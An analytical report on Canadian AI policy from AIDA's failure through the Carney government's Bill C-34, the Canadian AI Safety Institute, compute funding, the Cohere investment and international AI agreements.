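Bill C-27 passed second reading in April 2023, ten months after its introduction, and went to the industry committee, which began hearings that September. The Chamber of Commerce had already asked Parliament to split AIDA from the privacy bill to allow fuller consultation, and later complained that the committee had planned only five hearings on AIDA after the amendments.

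The committee began voting on individual clauses in April 2024. It started with the privacy provisions and stalled on them, partly over whether to create a new tribunal to hear privacy appeals. It never reached clause 39, which contained AIDA. In the autumn, a dispute over documents about a federal green-technology fund paralysed the House, where the Liberals had no majority. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued and the bill died.

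Prorogation was the immediate cause of the bill's failure, but AIDA was probably not close to passing. It still needed committee approval, two more stages in the House and the whole Senate process, and an election was due by October 2025. The government could have lost power before the bill passed.

Poor drafting was the larger cause of AIDA's failure. The government took 17 months to produce a definition of high-impact systems and rules for general-purpose ones. Brandusescu and Sieber similarly argue that missed opportunities delayed the act until it died. Bundling AIDA with privacy legislation made the delay worse, because it had to wait behind largely unrelated arguments about privacy. A separate AI bill would not necessarily have moved faster, since the business groups that wanted one also wanted more time. Party conflict mattered most in the last few months, after the government had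 already used up two years. Stevenson and da Mota point out in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It* that AIDA died "without producing a single enforceable rule".

### The voluntary code and the other bills

In September 2023, while AIDA was in committee, Champagne published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI systems. Signatories promised to assess risks, test their systems against misuse, publish information about capabilities and training data, label AI-generated content and have people monitor the systems. Early signatories included the AI developer Cohere, BlackBerry, OpenText and Telus. No regulator checked compliance, and a company that broke its promises faced no penalty under the code. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, rejected it, saying Canada needed more builders, not more referees.

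Two other bills dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act of February 2024, would have required social media platforms to remove sexual deepfakes shared without consent within 24 hours. Bill C-65, introduced the next month, would have extended the ban on impersonating candidates and election officials to computer-generated voices and images. Both bills died when Parliament was prorogued.

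The government also consulted the public on copyright and generative AI from October 2023 to January 2024. It asked whether developers should need permission to train AI on protected works, who owns AI-generated material, and who is liable when a system copies someone's work. Trudeau left office without proposing legislation on any of these questions.

### What the Carney government has proposed

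Mark Carney's government has not revived AIDA. In June 2026, it released a social media bill, a privacy bill and a national strategy called *AI for All* within about two weeks (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study of how adults with different skills might judge the strategy, lists the strategy's main regulatory plans: privacy reform, online safety laws, watermarking, and a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy products.

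Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced on 10 June, contains the main new rules for AI. It would temporarily bar children under 16 from having social media accounts. It would also make chatbot companies reduce the risk of harmful output, set up procedures for users in crisis and, according to DLA Piper (2026), stop chatbots from posing as humans. It sets no age limit for chatbots. The culture minister, Marc Miller, said chatbots could be very damaging to children but also had a role in education, CKOM reported.

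The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission, an independent body that could conduct audits, order companies to comply and impose penalties, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. This would address one of the main objections to AIDA. The commission would also oversee private-sector privacy under the companion Bill C-36, according to Gowling WLG's *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada*.

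Other features closely resemble AIDA's. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* lists maximum penalties of $10 million or 3% of global revenue, and $20 million or 5% for offences, whichever is greater. The 3% penalty is stronger than AIDA's because the regulator could impose it administratively, without a criminal conviction. The bill also leaves key elements to regulations. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) defends this as a way to respond to new risks, much as ISED had defended AIDA. Law professor Michael Geist's *Everything All At Once* (2026) calls the bill a risky "trust us" bet and criticises it for combining so many subjects.

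In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill "an important first step" whose effect would depend on the details. LeBrun (2026) reports in *Mark Carney's Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users* that by November a growing number of groups thought the bill went too far, and that some warned age checks could harm vulnerable communities.

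C-34 is much narrower than the amended AIDA. It covers chatbots offered to the public, but it drops the list of high-impact uses and the general requirement that general-purpose systems be independently checked before release. A company selling software to rank job applicants would have had a full set of duties under AIDA, but would have none under C-34 unless its product were also a chatbot.

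## What came of the 2024 AI budget, the safety institute and the international agreements?

On 7 April 2024, nine days before the federal budget, Trudeau announced $2.4 billion for AI, more than four-fifths of it for computing power. The package also created the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which has funded research and joined international tests but has no legal power over AI companies. Most of the AI agreements Canada joined under Trudeau were voluntary, and it does not appear to have ratified the one binding treaty it signed. Mark Carney's government kept the institute and the computing programmes and gave them more money.

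### The $2.4 billion package

The Prime Minister's Office listed six measures, which add up to $2,405.1 million.

| Measure | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for researchers and companies | $2 billion | 83.2% |
| Start-ups, and AI adoption in sectors such as farming and health care, through regional development agencies | $200 million | 8.3% |
| Help for small and medium-sized firms to build and use AI, through the National Research Council | $100 million | 4.2% |
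| Retraining for workers whose jobs AI may disrupt | $50 million | 2.1% |
| CAISI | $50 million | 2.1% |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner | $5.1 million | 0.2% |

The smallest item was for enforcing AIDA. The bill never passed, so the commissioner's office never opened.

When the institute launched that November, Yoshua Bengio called it "an important step" towards robust safety guarantees for the most advanced models, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). He also said the speed of AI development made "substantial investment in AI safety research essential". It is unclear from this whether he considered $50 million substantial.

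There is a good case that the institute was underfunded. The government gave it $50 million over five years and set aside $2 billion, 40 times as much, for computing. Britain had put £100 million, roughly $170 million, into the body that became its safety institute in 2023.

On the other hand, the American institute started with only about US$10 million. CAISI could also draw on researchers whom the government already paid, and some of the new computing power could go to safety work. Chips cost far more than researchers, so the 2% share means little by itself. A budget of $10 million a year can support a respectable grant programme, but it is small for an organisation that is supposed to test the most advanced models independently.

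### Where the computing money went

The government consulted on the $2 billion in the summer of 2024 and published its Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy that December. The strategy divided the money into three parts:

- up to $1 billion for public supercomputers, mainly for researchers;
- up to $700 million for the AI Compute Challenge, which supports companies that build or expand data centres in Canada;
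- up to $300 million for the AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of smaller companies' computing bills.

These amounts were upper limits, and spending has been slow. The November 2025 budget promised $925.6 million for public AI computing, but $800 million of that came from funds the government had already set aside. In June 2026, Canada's national AI strategy, *AI for All*, said the government would "continue delivering on" more than $2 billion in existing computing investments, but did not say how much had been spent. The public supercomputer is due by 2031, seven years after Trudeau's announcement.

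The same strategy estimates that Canada's commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. Private partners have proposed large data centres that would supply about 15% of that (0.85 gigawatts) by then, but the government was still finalising the agreements. It expects foreign cloud companies to provide much of the rest.

*AI for All* added $700 million to the Access Fund, which would bring it to about $1 billion. This part of the programme can probably help companies soonest, because they can rent computing time without waiting for new facilities to be built. It also does the least to build Canada's own computing capacity, unless the companies rent from Canadian suppliers.

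### The support for Cohere

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, builds language models for businesses and governments. In December 2024 Trudeau's government promised it up to $240 million to help it buy computing power from a new Canadian data centre. This was the first project announced under the compute strategy. It was an awkward first example of "sovereign" computing because, although the data would stay in Canada, an American company, CoreWeave, would run the centre and control its machines.

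Carney went much further, announcing on 29 October 2026 that the government would buy a stake in Cohere for up to $1.6 billion, alongside investors including the chipmaker NVIDIA. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), by 2030 Cohere must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least $1.7 billion to computing there. It must also keep its headquarters in Canada, which matters because Cohere had announced in April that it would merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*.

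Another condition is that Cohere keep working with CAISI. The government will pay in stages and require regular progress reports, so it should have some leverage if the company stops cooperating. But the published terms do not require Cohere to show CAISI a model before releasing it, or to act on what the institute finds.

### How the safety institute works

Champagne launched CAISI, an office within ISED, in Montreal on 12 November 2024. The office coordinates policy and deals with foreign partners, while two other organisations run the research. An American government body now has the same initials.

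CIFAR funds projects that researchers propose. The first co-directors of this programme were Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. The National Research Council, the government's main research organisation, carries out projects that the government either chooses, on subjects such as cybersecurity, or undertakes with institutes abroad.

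No statute gives CAISI the power to demand access to a model before its release, so it can test an unreleased system only if the developer agrees or a partner institute shares its access. The amended AIDA would have given a regulator the power to test systems, but the bill died, leaving no regulator to act on CAISI's advice.

CAISI's place in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) raises the same worry that critics had about AIDA. The department's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes safety work as a way to build the public trust "essential for successful AI adoption". *AI for All* makes a similar argument, citing a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI. Safety and adoption often go together, but they would conflict if CAISI found that a product the department was promoting was too dangerous to use. The institute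 has no legal independence to protect it in such a case.

Da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), researchers at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, welcomed the launch in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*. But they questioned whether the institute would concentrate on the most severe global risks, such as the loss of control over advanced systems. Its mandate allowed this, since one of its two research themes was systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". The other was synthetic content, such as deepfakes.

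They also wanted some of the money to go to lawyers and social scientists. They argued that someone has to work out who may permit the development of a dangerous system and how governments should respond together in an emergency.

Finally, Da Mota and Cass-Beggs asked what part safety would play in Canada's wider AI strategy. The next generation of general-purpose systems might cost tens of billions of dollars to develop, so Canada was unlikely to produce the next OpenAI or Anthropic. They thought the country might gain more from smaller systems designed to be safe from the start.

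### What the institute has produced

By November 2025, a year after the launch, CAISI had funded or started 25 research projects, according to the department's briefing note. Ten were short, risky projects that CIFAR announced in June 2025, on subjects including misinformation and making AI models follow human values. Two were longer collaborations, one on fake evidence and other synthetic content in the justice system and the other on AI models that treat speakers of some dialects worse. The National Research Council had begun the remaining 13, on deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents and methods for testing models.

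CAISI also signed a memorandum with Cohere on safety research and testing. It signed a $1 million partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Much of CAISI's other work took place in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU. CAISI hosted the network's third in-person meeting, in Vancouver. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it helped publish joint model tests and a list of tools for assessing risk. It also led work on synthetic content with Australia, and the network published the two countries' research agenda in July 2025.

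In another exercise, led by Singapore and Britain, CAISI helped test models in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. The work suits a small institute in a country of immigrants, because developers do much of their safety training in English, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

This is a reasonable first year for a research funder. It only partly addresses the concerns of da Mota and Cass-Beggs, because most of the named projects deal with existing harms, such as deepfakes and bias. The agent and alignment projects come closest to addressing the risk of losing control. The justice project clearly involves law, but the department's account mentions no work on how governments should jointly control dangerous systems.

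The account also doesn't describe any Canadian decision to delay or change the release of a model. The public record for 2026 contains more about plans than results. The new money was meant to let the institute track emerging risks and conduct "transparent evaluations" of models, which suggests that the government wanted it to do more testing.

### What Canada agreed to internationally

Between 2023 and 2025 Canada joined a series of AI declarations and partnerships. Only the Council of Europe convention was a treaty.

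| Agreement | Who acted for Canada | What Canada undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima AI Process (G7), 2023 | Trudeau | To encourage AI developers to follow a voluntary code of conduct |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Champagne | To help identify the risks of the most advanced AI and develop policies to match |
| Canada–EU Digital Partnership, November 2023 | Trudeau | To cooperate with the EU on AI and other digital policy |
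| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Trudeau, by video | To cooperate on AI safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Canada–France declaration, September 2024 | Trudeau | To work together on research, model testing and AI governance |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Trudeau | To support open, inclusive, safe and sustainable AI |
| Council of Europe AI convention, signed 11 February 2025 | The federal government | To protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from AI, once ratified |

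Voluntary agreements can still produce something useful. The Bletchley summit commissioned an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which Bengio chaired. At Seoul, governments agreed to link their safety institutes, which led to the network that CAISI joined six months later. Britain and Canada also began a partnership on the science of AI safety in the same month as the Seoul summit. Canada would probably have created some kind of institute without these meetings, since the April budget already included the money, but they gave the institute partners.

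The declaration with France was more specific than most. According to the Government of Canada (2024), both countries expected CAISI and a new French evaluation centre to work on testing advanced models. French and Canadian funding agencies would pay for joint research, and Canada would co-chair the Paris summit's working group on global AI governance. The two countries also promised to look for ways to promote AI in French. Neither country set a budget or a deadline for the safety work.

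About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, including China and India. The United States and Britain, Canada's two closest partners in AI safety, refused. Britain said the text was not practical enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Canada signed during the same visit on which Trudeau called for guardrails. Signing placed little burden on Canada, because the statement required no new law and no change by any company. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada later acknowledged that the Paris summit had put more emphasis on adoption and innovation than the earlier meetings.

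The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join its AI convention. Countries that ratify it must assess the risks and effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and ensure a remedy for people whose rights an AI system violates. The convention exempts national security and applies these duties to public bodies and companies acting for them. Each country may either apply the same duties to other companies or deal with the risks in its own way.

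Canada does not appear to have ratified the convention, and is not bound by it until it does. Cabinet decides whether to ratify, but under a long-standing policy the government first tables the treaty in the House of Commons and passes any laws needed to comply. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making already covers part of what the convention asks of federal departments. Meeting its requirements for the private sector would be harder, because AIDA, the obvious way to do so, had already died in Parliament.

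### What Carney kept and changed

Carney published *AI for All* on 4 June 2026. Swensrude's *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (2026) puts the strategy's total at $2.3 billion, including $50 million for CAISI. That is 2.2% of the total, nearly the same share the institute received in 2024. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) notes that the strategy mixes new measures with ones already announced, so its total is not strictly comparable with the 2024 total. The Canadian Press' *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as "light on timelines and details".

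The strategy keeps Trudeau's main priorities. It pays for talent, computing and adoption, and raises the number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs from 130 to nearly 200. It also sets a target for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. The largest change is that Carney also wants the government to own shares in the most promising companies, with the help of a new $500 million fund. Trudeau mostly gave companies grants and contributions.

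Sovereignty, meaning control over the AI systems and infrastructure the country relies on, has also become a much stronger argument for spending. In February 2026 Canada and Germany formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance to share models, infrastructure and research, and develop common standards for testing AI. The Cohere investment is part of the same policy.

Carney's government has also spent more on safety outside CAISI. In September 2026 Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said Canada was taking a "very leading" role by investing $150 million in Bengio's work on safer AI, according to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says*. That is three times CAISI's original budget. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design and can oversee other AI systems. Funding this work is close to what da Mota and Cass-Beggs had recommended,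 although the government put more than ten times as much into Cohere in October.

The diplomatic work sped up that autumn. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) reported that Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations on 21 September, and that Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI the next day.

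Under the renewed partnership with Britain, announced on 13 October, the two countries will develop compatible security standards, so that each can recognise the other's. They will share more information, including sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They will also hold regular exchanges on what the most advanced models can do and how to test them. These exchanges could help CAISI most, because Britain's institute has far more experience of testing such models. But Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) says only that the two countries are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

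In November, Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut down systems that go wrong. These promises are more concrete than those in the 2025 Paris statement. But the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear who would enforce the commitments, as Nichols (2026) noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

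Carney also speaks more directly about AI's dangers than Trudeau did in office. That month he called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" and cited economic, biological and democratic dangers, according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026).

Solomon's proposed answer is a global technology stability board. In September he said he had discussed an AI safety organisation with his foreign counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December, when the board did not yet exist, he told reporters that it was urgent and that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

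The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board monitors risks to the global financial system and recommends rules, but it cannot impose them. It has influence because its members include central banks and regulators with power over banks in their own countries. A technology board built the same way would need members with similar power over AI companies. Canada has no such regulator for the most advanced models, and the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, was still rejecting international regulation that September.
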